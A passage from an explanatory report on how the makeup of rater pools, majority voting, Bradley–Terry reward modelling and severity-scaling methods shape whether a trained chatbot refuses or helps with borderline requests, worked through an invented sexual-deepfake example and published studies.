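Rastogi and colleagues compared DIVE's raters with the trained safety raters who had judged the same images earlier. The trained raters passed many images that DIVE's raters considered harmful, especially images involving bias. Nobody had collected the trained raters' gender, age or ethnicity, so the researchers couldn't tell whether training or background explained the difference.

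Some published studies also use very unbalanced pools of raters. The 16 people who labelled data for *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) were all men with some training in machine learning. *SMARTER* (2025), a study of toxicity detection, used 14 American crowdworkers (ten women, three men and one non-binary person) to judge written explanations.

### How the make-up of a pool flips a vote

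In the invented pool, 60% of women and 30% of men object to request (c). Let *m* be the fraction of the pool who are men, so that 1 − *m* are women. The fraction who object is then:

0.6(1 − *m*) + 0.3*m* = 0.6 − 0.3*m*

If *m* is the share of raters who are men, the share of all raters who favour refusing is 0.6 − 0.3*m*. This is a majority when *m* < 1/3, so a model that follows the majority refuses if fewer than a third of the raters are men.

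| Men in the pool | Object to (c) | Majority favours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | Refusing |
| One quarter | 52.5% | Refusing |
| One third | 50% | Tie |
| One half | 45% | Helping |
| Three quarters | 37.5% | Helping |
| All | 30% | Helping |

Nobody changes their mind between the first row and the last. If the 16 men had the opinions of the men in this example, they would favour helping by about 70 to 30. Among the ten women and three men, about 53% would be expected to object. (The example gives no figure for non-binary raters.)

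More generally, suppose a fraction *w* of women and a smaller fraction *k* of men object, and men make up a fraction *m* of the raters. A majority then favours refusing when *m* < (*w* − 0.5)/(*w* − *k*). Changing the share of men can change the result only if *w* is above one half and *k* is below it, so it can't change the result on request (a).

If 53% of women and 37% of men objected, as Umbach and colleagues found for viewing, a half-male pool would still favour helping by 55 to 45. Because this gap between the sexes is narrower, the pool would have to be more lopsided to overturn that result, with men making up less than about 19% of it.

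A change in the pool that leads the AI to refuse one request can lead it to accept another. Suppose that the 45 people who object to (d), the love story, are 30 men and 15 women, which would fit The Future of Free Speech's survey, where women were more tolerant. The AI would then refuse (c) and write the story if the pool were three-quarters women, and do the reverse if it were three-quarters men. A developer who recruited either pool for convenience would determine both outcomes without intending to.

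### Balancing, reweighting and oversampling

The simplest remedy is to recruit equal numbers of men and women. For request (c), 45% of the raters then object, so the model helps. Balancing the pool ensures that the raters don't happen to be all men or mostly women, but it doesn't protect whichever side is outnumbered.

A balanced pool of raters can have equal numbers from each group or match the makeup of a population. DIVE has roughly equal numbers from five ethnic groups, which is good for comparing them but unlike the population of the United States or the United Kingdom. With equal groups, the average score for harm to oneself is about 0.96. If 60% of raters were white and the other four groups made up 10% each, the same group averages would give about 0.87. Which figure is correct depends on whose opinion the pool should reflect.

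Reweighting can correct an unbalanced pool after the ratings are collected. Suppose a pool has 80 men and 20 women, and 24 of the men and 12 of the women object to (c). Without weighting, 36% of the pool objects. To make each sex count for half, the developer multiplies each man's vote by 0.625 and each woman's by 2.5. The objectors then total 15 + 30 = 45 out of 100, the same as in a balanced pool.

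Giving men and women equal total weight works poorly when one group is very small. With 96 men and four women, each woman's vote counts for 12.5 points out of 100. If 29 men and two women object, the weighted total is about 40 and the model helps. If a third woman objects, the total rises to about 53 and the model refuses. Weighting also can't recover women's opinions if the pool includes no women.

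A developer could instead recruit more of the people at risk. For example, most sexual deepfakes found online depict women, so a pool might be three-quarters women, and the model would then learn to refuse (c). Whether this is a good remedy depends on what the ratings are for. If raters supply evidence about harm, it makes sense to recruit more of the people who know most about it. If they are voting on behalf of the public, oversampling gives some people extra votes, and the developer needs to justify that openly, as it would any rule that weights groups.

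People in the targeted group are sometimes more lenient than other raters. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), women gave lower toxicity scores than other raters did to content targeting women, but Asian raters gave higher scores than others did to content targeting Asian people. Wang and colleagues describe an image whose prompt involved a racist slur against Black people. Every Black rater judged the image safe, and every other rater judged it unsafe. Oversampling Black raters would have made a model more permissive in that case. That might be right if they understood the image better, but developers who oversample a targeted group to make a model more cautious will sometimes get the opposite.

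Oversampling women also can't show what the celebrity herself thinks of request (c), because other women may share some of her fears but don't know what she would want.

### Whether gender is a good stand-in for opinion

All three remedies use gender as a guide to what people think, but it predicts individual raters' scores as poorly as it predicted survey answers. On a common measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, Ali and colleagues found agreement on toxicity of only 0.38 among women and the same among men. In DIVE, agreement was 0.25 among women, 0.24 among men and 0.24 between the two, so women agreed with each other hardly more than they agreed with men.

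People in narrower groups sometimes agree with one another more. Black raters aged 18 to 27, for example, agreed noticeably more among themselves than with everyone else (0.33 against 0.24). But recruiting such specific groups quickly becomes expensive, and 0.33 is still far from full agreement.

Aroyo and colleagues defend using demographic groups as proxies for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. Even a weak proxy can change the result of a close vote, as it does for request (c). Agreement within each sex is low, which is a reason not to treat a few women as speaking for all women, but an all-male pool can still skew the result.

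Researchers could also measure raters' experiences and attitudes, which could help explain why they disagree about sexual deepfakes. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, reports that some datasets already include this information. One records raters' attitudes to race and free speech, and another, by Kumar and colleagues, records their earlier experience of toxic content.

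Using it to choose the raters is riskier. If a developer filled 45% of a pool with people known to oppose helping with (c), the result would be 45% opposed. Choosing raters by gender and age doesn't fix the result in advance, and a developer can compare the pool with a census. To match the public's mix of opinions, a developer would first have to survey the public, because no census records how many people think a chatbot should help someone find a sexual deepfake.

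## Majority rule and what a reward model learns from pooled comparisons

Under majority rule, the model should help with request (c), because 55 raters favour helping and 45 object. Standard training often produces a model that helps too, but the same 100 opinions can also produce one that refuses, depending on how consistently the raters choose and which replies they compare.

### The case for majority rule

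One argument for majority rule is that it treats raters as equals, because nobody's vote counts for more if they feel strongly or belong to a particular group. It also requires only knowing which reply each rater prefers, which a pairwise comparison records, so the developer doesn't have to decide whether one person's −6 is six times as strong as another person's +1.

With two options, raters also have nothing to gain by exaggerating. An objector who changes −6 to −600 still has one vote, and voting for the reply they like less could only help that reply win. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) that this can hold across many requests at once. In their model, no rater can do better by misreporting if the developer settles each request by a vote in which extra support never counts against a reply.

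The best-known argument for majority rule is a theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May published in 1952. May proved that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only voting method that meets four conditions. The method must always give a result, even if it is a tie. It must treat all voters alike and both options alike. A voter's change of mind in an option's favour must never hurt that option, and must always break a tie in its favour.

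The theorem covers only methods that use the direction of each preference, not its strength, so it can't show that majority rule is better than a method that adds up strengths. The condition that both options be treated alike is also debatable here. A developer who thinks helping wrongly is worse than refusing wrongly might require two-thirds of raters to favour helping. Every rater would still count equally, and the model would refuse (c), but it would also refuse (d), the love story, which has the same 55 to 45 split.

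Equal votes also mean that the person with the most at stake gets no more than one vote. If the celebrity in (c) joined the pool and objected, the count would be 55 to 46.

### What training learns from two replies

Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. It turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater picks one reply over the other:

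P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

Here *d* is A's score minus B's. When the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it 73%, and a gap of 6 makes it 99.75%.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable. Suppose each of the 100 raters compares a reply that helps with (c) and a reply that refuses, and always picks the one they prefer. If *p* is the predicted probability of choosing the helpful reply, training maximises

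55 ln *p* + 45 ln(1 − *p*)

The maximum is at *p* = 0.55, the share of raters who chose helping. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for *d* then gives

*d* = ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20

With two replies, the learned gap is the logarithm of the vote ratio. It would still be 0.20 if every objector's rating were −600 or −0.01, because the comparisons would be the same.

### How a narrow lead grows

The developer next trains the language model on these scores, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, set out the known formula for the best trade-off. Each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(score/penalty). For two replies, this means:

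new odds of helping = old odds × e^(*d*/penalty)

If the starting model helps half the time and the penalty is 0.1, the new odds of helping are e^(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4 to 1, so the model helps about 88% of the time. Because *d* is the logarithm of 55/45, these odds equal 55/45 raised to the tenth power.

| Penalty | How often the model helps with (c) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
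| 0.05 | 98% |

The result also depends on the starting model. If it helped with such requests only 10% of the time, training with the same scores and a penalty of 0.1 would raise that rate to about 45%, so the majority's choice would still be the less common reply.

Supporters of majority rule need not see this amplification as a fault, since their rule would have the model help every time. Keeping the model at helping 55% of the time would do little for the objectors, because a user who asked three times would get help at least once about 91% of the time. Amplification is a bigger problem where people want a variety of answers. Halpern and colleagues describe research on "preference collapse", in which strong optimisation concentrates a model on a few favoured outputs and makes majority views even more dominant.

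### When raters' choices are noisy

Real raters don't always pick the reply they prefer, especially when they hardly care which one wins. The Bradley–Terry formula can also describe this kind of wavering within one person. Suppose that each rater's stated strength is the gap *d* in their own mind. A supporter at +1 then picks the helpful reply 73.1% of the time, and an objector at −6 picks it 0.25% of the time. Across the pool, the share of comparisons that favour helping is:

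0.55 × 0.731 + 0.45 × 0.0025 = 0.40

Refusal now wins about 60% of the comparisons, so the learned gap is ln(0.403/0.597), or −0.39. With the same starting model and penalty as before, the model helps only about 2% of the time. Nobody's opinion has changed, but supporters, whose preference is weak, choose inconsistently, while objectors almost always choose refusal.

Pooled comparisons can therefore carry some information about intensity, but only up to a limit. Objectors at −6 already choose refusal 99.75% of the time, so the data would hardly change if they felt a hundred times more strongly. This limit can also change the result, as the last two rows of this table show.

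| Raters | Share for helping if raters always pick the reply they prefer | Share for helping if choices follow strengths | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 at +1, 45 at −6 | 55% | 40% | −215 |
| 55 at +1, 45 at −600 | 55% | 40% | −26,945 |
| 80 at +1, 20 at −6 | 80% | 59% | −40 |
| 55 at +3, 45 at −6 | 55% | 52% | −105 |

Adding up the strengths favours refusing in all four rows, but noisy comparisons favour it only in the first two. When supporters are at +1, objectors who make up less than about 32% of the pool can't win, however strongly they feel. Once the 55 supporters are above about +2.3, the other 45 can't win either, however strongly they object.

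The learned gap is also much smaller than the average strength in the pool. In the running example, the average strength is −2.15, which would correspond to choosing the helpful reply 10% of the time. The pooled figure is 40%, because averaging people's probabilities gives a different result from converting their average strength into a probability.

A developer also cannot work out the average strength of raters' preferences from the pooled figure. A different pool, with 30 raters at +6 and 70 at −1.75, would also favour helping in about 40% of comparisons, but its strengths add up to +57.5. Training on either pool would produce the same model, although their totals have opposite signs. Shirali and colleagues conclude that no method can learn average strengths from anonymous comparisons, but they find that an approximate correction is possible if the developer knows which pairs of comparisons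 came from the same rater.

Noise in raters' choices gives them a reason to exaggerate again. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when raters choose more consistently the more strongly they feel, a rater always gains by acting as though they felt more strongly. In the running example, the 55 supporters could raise the share for helping from 40% to 55% by choosing it every time, while the objectors have almost nothing left to gain. It would be hard to call this dishonest, because a careful rater with a mild preference might also choose helping every time, and training can't distinguish that from a strong preference.

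How consistent people are depends on the task. Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed one set of choices about kidney allocation in which respondents changed their answers on 6.9% of repeated questions. They were much more consistent than a supporter who picks the less preferred reply 27% of the time. A pool that consistent on (c) would probably produce a model that helps.

### More than two replies

A model can help, refuse, refuse and explain why, or suggest something else. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when there are more than two possible replies like this, pooled training ranks them by Borda count, which here means the average share of comparisons a reply wins against the others.

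This happens because training adjusts each reply's score until the formula predicts as many wins for that reply as it actually had. A higher score always means more predicted wins against the same competing replies, so the reply with the highest score must have the best average record.

Suppose the raters of (c) compare three replies: one that helps, one that declines and explains the harm, and one that bluntly refuses. The 55 supporters rank them in that order. The 45 objectors rank the reply that explains the harm first, the blunt refusal second and the helpful reply last.

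| Reply | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Help | 55% and 55% | 55% |
| Decline and explain | 45% and 100% | 72.5% |
| Refuse bluntly | 45% and 0% | 22.5% |

Declining with an explanation gets the highest score, although 55 of the 100 raters would rather the model helped. Without the blunt refusal, helping would win by 55 to 45. The blunt refusal changes the outcome, even though nobody ranks it first, because it adds comparisons that declining with an explanation wins easily.

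The choice of draft replies can also shift the result towards helping. Suppose the developer replaces the blunt refusal with a clumsy version of helping that everyone likes less than the good version. The supporters still prefer it to declining, and the objectors still put declining first. The good version of helping now averages 77.5% and declining 45%. This shift comes entirely from the developer's change to the drafts, since nobody has changed their mind about (c).

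This also happens with real opinions. Shirali and colleagues used a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. From the answers they estimated how strongly Republicans, Democrats and everyone else favoured each of the four responses. The Borda count ranked the third response highest, although it was no group's favourite, while the average strength of preference ranked the fourth highest. A modest change in how often each response appeared in comparisons changed the Borda winner.

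Whether this is a defect depends on what the developer wants. Halpern and colleagues explain that a Borda count favours replies that most people find acceptable over those that divide them. Declining with an explanation may be a sensible compromise on (c). On a request for a poem, the same tendency could lead to a bland reply.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imagined chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which saves them a little time but deprives poorer students of information they badly need. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous", and they don't conclude that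 strong preferences should always prevail. They prove that the Borda count ranks replies in the same order as average strength of preference when disagreement is spread in the same way across every reply. Disagreement isn't spread that way on (c), because objections concentrate on the reply that helps.

The researchers also trained reward models on comparisons from raters judging which response was more helpful, on an equal number from raters judging which was more harmless, and on both sets together. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer 52.4% of the time, and the model trained on harmlessness preferred it 3.7% of the time. The pooled model preferred it 25.1% of the time, a compromise that neither set of raters had asked for.

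A different kind of reward model learned a range of possible scores for each response. When the researchers judged each response by a score near the bottom of its range, the rate fell to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method doesn't require a record of which raters used which standard, so it could be useful to developers whose instructions leave raters to choose their own.

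All these results assume that training can give each reply its own score. A real reward model calculates scores from features that many replies share, so changing one score changes others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that Bradley–Terry training can then fail basic tests of a voting rule. In some cases every rater prefers one reply to another, but the reward model ranks the two the wrong way round because doing so lets it fit other comparisons better. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that produces fewer of these failures.

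### How much satisfaction pooled training can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average satisfaction a method can lose by learning only from comparisons. It divides the highest average satisfaction any model could achieve by the average the trained model achieves. A method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take.

In request (c), suppose each objector gets 6 units of satisfaction from a refusal, each supporter gets 1 unit from help, and nobody gets anything from the reply they reject. Refusing yields 270 units in total and helping yields 55, so a model that always helps has a ratio of 270/55, or about 4.9. If raters always pick the reply they prefer, the ratio has no upper limit, because the objectors' satisfaction from a refusal could grow without changing any votes.

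Noisy choices put a limit on the loss. Gölz and colleagues measure satisfaction from 0 to 1 and use β for how reliably raters choose. At β = 5, a rater who gets 1 from one reply and 0 from another picks the better one 99.3% of the time. When each rater makes one comparison and there are many possible replies, no method can guarantee a ratio better than:

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At β = 5 this is about 2.5. For standard training without a penalty, Gölz and colleagues prove that the ratio is never worse than the square of this figure, about 6.4.

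To prove that some loss is unavoidable, Gölz and colleagues use a pool similar to the one for (c). A small minority cares intensely about one reply, and the majority slightly prefers each of the others. They choose the size of the minority so that every comparison splits evenly. The data then look like coin tosses, so no method can use them to find the reply that would bring the most satisfaction.

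The penalty for moving away from the starting model can make the worst-case loss grow exponentially with β. This can happen when most comparisons involve a reply that the starting model almost never gives. Training then scores the model's usual replies by how they fare against the rare one, and can rank them in the wrong order. The example relies on a large mismatch between the replies in the comparisons and those the model usually gives, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the loss can be without one. Haghtalab has since co-written a follow-up paper subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner" (2026).

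An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee, about 2.5 at β = 5, with or without the penalty. It looks for a mix of replies that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons, rather than giving each reply a score. With only two replies and no penalty, this is the same as majority rule, so it would not help the objectors to (c) if everyone chose consistently.

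Group averages can hide further losses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, show that a model that knows which groups its users belong to can meet the same guarantee for every group at once. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, their method reduced the ratio for the worst-served group from 1.28 to 1.08. But coffee drinkers bear the results of their own choice, whereas in (c), giving each group of users the reply it prefers could leave the celebrity worse off.

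### Tests on people's actual choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues provide some evidence about what usually happens, rather than what happens in the worst case, starting from a new description of pooled training. They summarise a model's behaviour as a list of numbers, called its "impact". Each number measures how much the model's choices deliver of one feature that people care about, and a person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of these numbers. Under certain conditions, pooled training has the same impact as picking one rater at random for each request and doing what that rater chooses.

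The conditions are that people's preferences fit the weighted-sum description, the training requests resemble those the model later receives, and the model gives each reply as often as the learned scores predict. The last condition rules out the amplification described above, so for (c) with consistent raters, the model would help 55% of the time instead of 88%.

Following a randomly chosen rater can lose almost all the available satisfaction when a few people care strongly and most mildly disagree with them. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how much it loses on four sets of real choices: which patient should receive a kidney, who should receive donated food, which characters a self-driving car should spare in a Moral Machine dilemma, and which of two AI replies is better. The AI replies came from comparisons Zhang and colleagues had collected.

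| Choices | Average lead of the majority over the minority | Satisfaction lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 points | 15.7% |
| AI replies | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 41 points | 41.8% |

The losses are relative to a model that maximises total satisfaction, and both models are scored by how much they improve on random choice. The losses apply to pooled training only if raters always choose the reply they prefer and carry equal weight on every question. Even so, a loss of 16% to 42% is substantial, and it was larger where opinion was more evenly divided.

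The disagreements over the kidney and food choices resemble disagreement about severity, because people mostly agreed on which way each consideration should count but not on how much. Agreeing on the direction did not guarantee a small loss, since the loss was 31% for the food choices.

Request (c) would be harder than any of these, because its majority leads by only 10 points and its minority cares six times as much. Following a random rater would do slightly worse than tossing a coin on that request. An average over many requests could easily hide such a case.

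The tests also count only the satisfaction of the people who made the choices. The welfare of the patients waiting for kidneys affects the totals only if the respondents happened to care about it. The same would be true for the people depicted in sexual deepfakes.

### Majority labels in safety classifiers

Many chatbots also rely on a safety classifier, a separate program that screens requests or replies and blocks those it classifies as harmful. If its developer labels each training example by majority vote, an example that 45% of raters call harmful gets the same "safe" label as one that nobody objects to. Small panels preserve some of this disagreement by chance, because objectors will sometimes be in the majority, but very large panels would label every such example "safe".

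A developer who keeps the share of raters who object has more choice. A classifier trained on those shares could block anything that at least 30% of people would call harmful. This threshold also departs from treating both options alike, but the developer can state it openly and defend it.

Majority labels also change the voting rule that a reward model follows. According to Halpern and colleagues, it becomes the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the three-reply example, helping wins both of its contests by 55 to 45, so the model now helps instead of declining with an explanation, which had the best Borda count.

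### The four requests under majority rule

The surveys give rough figures for how majority rule would treat the four requests. Their questions were about people's conduct rather than a model's, so the shares below are only proxies for real ratings. The last column assumes consistent raters, two possible replies, a starting model that helps half the time, and a penalty of 0.1.

| Request | Share who object | Majority favours | Trained model helps |
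|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Sexual deepfake for public posting | 94% | Refusing | Almost never |
| (b) Sexual deepfake for private viewing | 82% | Refusing | Almost never |
| (c) Finding existing ones, invented pool | 45% | Helping | 88% |
| (c) Finding existing ones, survey figure | 53% | Refusing | 23% |
| (d) Love story, invented pool | 45% | Helping | 88% |
| (d) Love story, stricter invented pool | 60% | Refusing | 2% |

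For (a), 94% of Brigham and colleagues' respondents rejected sharing in the median scenario. For (b), 82% rejected creation in the sexual scenario they objected to least. Noise or the choice of raters would be unlikely to overturn majorities this large. People may judge public posting much more severely than private viewing, but amplification removes that difference because the model refuses both requests almost every time.

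The result for (c) is unstable. If the share who object rises from 45% to 53%, the share who rejected seeking out such videos in Brigham and colleagues' survey, the model goes from usually helping to usually refusing. A different balance of men and women among the raters could cause a change of that size. So could inconsistent supporters or an extra draft reply, even with the same raters.

For (d), a pool of raters from a tolerant country would train a model that writes the love story, and a pool with 60% against would train one that almost never does. If (c) and (d) receive identical ratings, the model will treat them the same way, whether raters choose consistently or waver, even though only (c) involves a real person.

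## Measuring severity and comparing it between people

An intensity-weighted rule would give a strong objector to request (c) more say than a mild supporter. In the invented pool, the objector's −6 and the supporter's +1 are on the same scale by assumption. With real raters, a developer needs a way to elicit such numbers and some reason to believe that one person's 6 means the same as another's.

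### Ways of asking how bad something is

Many safety projects use a fixed scale, such as the 0 to 4 scale in the DIVE image ratings. Fixed scales are quick to use, but a rater who has given one image a 4 has no higher score left for a much worse one. The steps may also be unequal. Whitfill and Slocum point out that a 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as a 1 out of 5, which is a problem for any rule that adds scores.

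Open-ended ratings let people score a harm as high as they like. But each rater then chooses their own unit, and a few enormous answers can outweigh everyone else's.

A developer can also ask raters about trade-offs. Suppose a rater scores "nothing bad happens" as 0 and "the model makes a sexual deepfake and the user posts it publicly" as 100. The developer asks what chance of the public deepfake would be as bad as the model certainly helping with (c). If the rater answers 30%, (c) scores 30 for that rater. Whitfill and Slocum suggest lottery choices of this kind for future work. The answers show how bad one rater considers each outcome relative to the others, but another rater's 100 could still stand for a much stronger or weaker feeling.

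Giving each rater a budget of, say, 100 points forces them to set priorities and gives everyone the same total weight. It also favours people with a single concern. A rater who objects only to the love story in (d) can put all 100 points on it. Someone who objects to all three deepfake requests might put 50 on (a), 30 on (b) and 20 on (c). Their objection to (c) would then count a fifth as much as the first rater's objection to (d), even if the first rater only mildly dislikes the story.

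Money is another possible unit. Whitfill and Slocum showed five raters over 25,000 pairs of replies and asked how much they would pay to replace the worse reply with the better one. This took the raters roughly 6% to 10% longer than just picking the better reply. In a small experiment where raters could also compare whole models, training on these sums selected a rater's preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on ordinary comparisons. So the sums carried some information about how strongly raters preferred a reply, even though nobody had to pay.

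Whitfill and Slocum focus on a single developer's preferences, so they don't have to settle whether $5 from a rich rater reflects as much concern as $5 from a poor one. But they divide each rater's answers by their spread, so that a rater can't gain influence by naming larger sums throughout.

A single severity rating also combines several judgements. *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online* (Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which 40 experts and 12 ordinary social media users sorted and discussed online harms. It identifies four types of harm (physical, emotional, relational and financial) and eight considerations that affect severity, including intent, scale and the victim's vulnerability. Two raters could both give a sexual deepfake a 4, one because of the distress it causes and the other because the person depicted might lose a job.

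### A fine for every harm

*Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey that used open-ended sums of money. The participants were 1,696 Facebook users, about 200 each in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. The survey covered 66 types of harmful content, from clickbait to terrorism. Each participant rated a random 33, so each type received about 100 ratings per country.

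Participants imagined seeing the content on Facebook, such as a post calling people from a certain country insects. They said how much they would fine the person who posted it, and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately, ahead of other content. Both answers were in local currency with no upper limit, and the researchers averaged them into one severity score. Participants also rated on a five-point scale how upsetting the content was.

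The two methods gave very different results. American participants judged images of child exploitation to be the most severe harm and "engagement abuse", which often means clickbait, the least severe.

| Measure (United States) | Child exploitation imagery | Engagement abuse | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point scale | 4.68 | 2.48 | 1.88 |
| Open-ended sums, after adjustment | 258,633 | 17,453 | 14.8 |

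This difference would matter a great deal under a rule that adds up the strength of people's reactions. On the five-point scale, two people's reactions to clickbait outweigh one person's reaction to child exploitation imagery, while with the open-ended sums it would take 15 people's reactions to do so.

Severity rose faster and faster towards the top of the ranking in all eight countries. On the curves Jiang and colleagues fitted, each step up the ranking raised severity by about 3% in the United States and 1.5% in India. On the five-point scale, the rise was closer to a straight line. They think this may be because participants could choose nothing above "extremely upsetting". Participants also used that scale to rate their own reaction, not what the poster or Facebook should pay, so its upper limit may not explain the whole difference.

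Participants in different countries mostly agreed about the most and least severe harms and disagreed about those in between. Sexual images of adults shared without consent ranked relatively high in Egypt and relatively low in Brazil and the United States. Participants in Egypt also gave high rankings to sexual solicitation and sexually explicit language. The median rank of sexual content there was 21.5 out of 66, compared with 32 in the United States and 39.5 in Brazil. Some Egyptian participants may therefore have objected to sexual material in general, as well as to the wrong done to the person shown. A fine can't separate these objections, although the difference between them distinguishes request (c) from request (d). Jiang and colleagues didn't ask for reasons, and they warn against explaining the rankings with cultural stereotypes.

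The low American ranking differs from the result of another survey, possibly because the two studies were designed differently. The University of Michigan's *More harm perceived globally regarding online harassment* (2023) describes a study of nearly 4,000 people in 14 countries. In every country, including the United States, sharing sexual photos taken without permission ranked as the most harmful act. That study compared this act only with rumours, insults and malicious messages. The same act could easily come first in a list of four and much lower in a list of 66 that includes terrorism and child abuse. The Michigan researchers also asked about photos "of you", while Jiang's participants imagined seeing a post about someone else.

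### What capping and stretching decide

Jiang and colleagues couldn't use the raw sums because some participants had entered absurdly large amounts and the eight currencies weren't comparable. So they made two adjustments, each of which also settles a moral question.

They first capped the answers at the 95th percentile, lowering any higher answer to that value. This prevents a joker or a fanatic from determining the average, but it also discards information if the largest answers come from the people who know most about the harm. Suppose that 96 of 100 raters give a request a harm rating of zero, while four past victims rate it at 600. If the developer caps each request separately, the cap is zero, so the victims' answers become zero too. In the ten-country survey by Umbach and colleagues, no more than 3.7% of respondents in any country reported being victims of a sexual deepfake, so all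 the victims in a representative pool could fall within the capped group.

The researchers then stretched each participant's answers to run from 0 to 550,000, which was the median of the highest sums that participants had entered:

stretched answer = 550,000 × (answer − own lowest) / (own highest − own lowest)

Suppose one participant fines clickbait $0, an insult $100 and a sexual deepfake $1,000, while another fines them $0, $1 and $10. After stretching, both participants have scores of 0, 55,000 and 550,000. If the second participant is poor, or used to small fines, the adjustment is probably fair. But that participant may instead think that nothing online is very serious, in which case stretching overstates how serious they consider the insult and the deepfake.

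Equal ranges are attractive because they give everyone the same maximum influence. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) notes that they stop people from overshadowing others by reporting extreme numbers. However, they also prevent anyone from registering as more strongly affected overall than others. Once Jiang's data are stretched to equal ranges, they can still show that Egyptians ranked one harm above another, but not whether Egyptians were more troubled than Brazilians by online harm in general.

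Stretching also makes each person's scale depend on which harms they saw. Each participant saw a random half of the harms, so about half of the participants never saw child exploitation imagery. Their top score went to another harm, perhaps one they would have scored much lower if the worst harm had been on their list.

The repairs also affect the ratio of almost 15. Subtracting each person's lowest answer makes ratios larger. For example, the repairs turn fines of $100 and $1,000, a ratio of 10, into 0 and 550,000. The smaller ratio is just as sensitive to arbitrary choices. If the five points ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the American ratio would be about 2.5 instead of 1.88. The survey is good evidence that fixed scales compress severe harms, but it gives much less reason to treat "15 times as bad" as a measurement.

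Jiang and colleagues still think such ratios are useful as a starting point for deciding the order in which moderators handle content. But they say public perceptions shouldn't be the gold standard for policy, partly because people who rarely encounter severe harms may misjudge their effects.

### How two options turn intensity into one vote

The method economists call relative utilitarianism scores each person's options from 0 for their worst to 1 for their best, adds the scores across people, and picks the option with the highest total. The result depends heavily on which options set the ends of each person's scale.

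For (c), suppose the only options are helping and refusing. A supporter rates helping +1 and refusing 0, which become 1 and 0. An objector rates helping −6 and refusing 0, which become 0 and 1, as they would if the objector had rated helping −600. With 55 supporters and 45 objectors, helping gets 55 points and refusing gets 45. Rescaling over these two options therefore discards the intensities a developer has collected and gives the same result as majority rule.

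*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) borrows an example that shows why this is troubling. Someone must choose between two options for five children. Under the first, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of a treatable illness. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four children prefer the first option, so it wins 4 to 1 when stretching is done over the two options.

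The remedy is to set each child's range using options that aren't currently available, such as that child's own death. The extra toy then becomes a tiny fraction of each healthy child's range, and the cure wins. Peitler and Schlag analyse both ways of setting the range, starting from conditions similar to those that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows no rule can meet all at once. If they let the ranking depend on which options are available, the remaining conditions lead to a range based on those options alone, and if they let it depend on preferences about unavailable options, the conditions lead to a range based on every possible option.

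The wider range can also restore the intensities in (c). Suppose it includes a third outcome, in which the model makes a sexual deepfake for public posting. Supporters rate this −9 and objectors rate it −12. A supporter's range is now 10 units, and getting help with (c) is worth one tenth of it. An objector's range is 12 units, and a refusal is worth half of it, so refusing wins.

Suppose there is a fourth outcome, in which the model posts sexual deepfakes of thousands of people. Objectors rate it −90, while supporters think it is no worse than posting one deepfake. Adding this outcome shrinks the refusal to one fifteenth of an objector's range, so helping wins again.

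| Outcomes that set the range | Total for helping | Total for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Helping and refusing | 55 | 45 |
| The same, plus one public deepfake | 77.5 | 94.5 |
| The same, plus thousands of public deepfakes | 97 | 94.5 |

Nobody in the pool would choose the fourth outcome, and their views of (c) haven't changed. Adding or removing options that are worse for everyone can change the result, a weakness that Arrow noted in 1951, according to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024). One response is to fix the list of outcomes in advance and make it broad enough to include each person's best and worst possible outcome, as the economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens assumed in their 1999 defence of the rule. For a chatbot, someone would still have to write that list, and in this example that person would decide the result.

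### Whether a group's scores rise with severity

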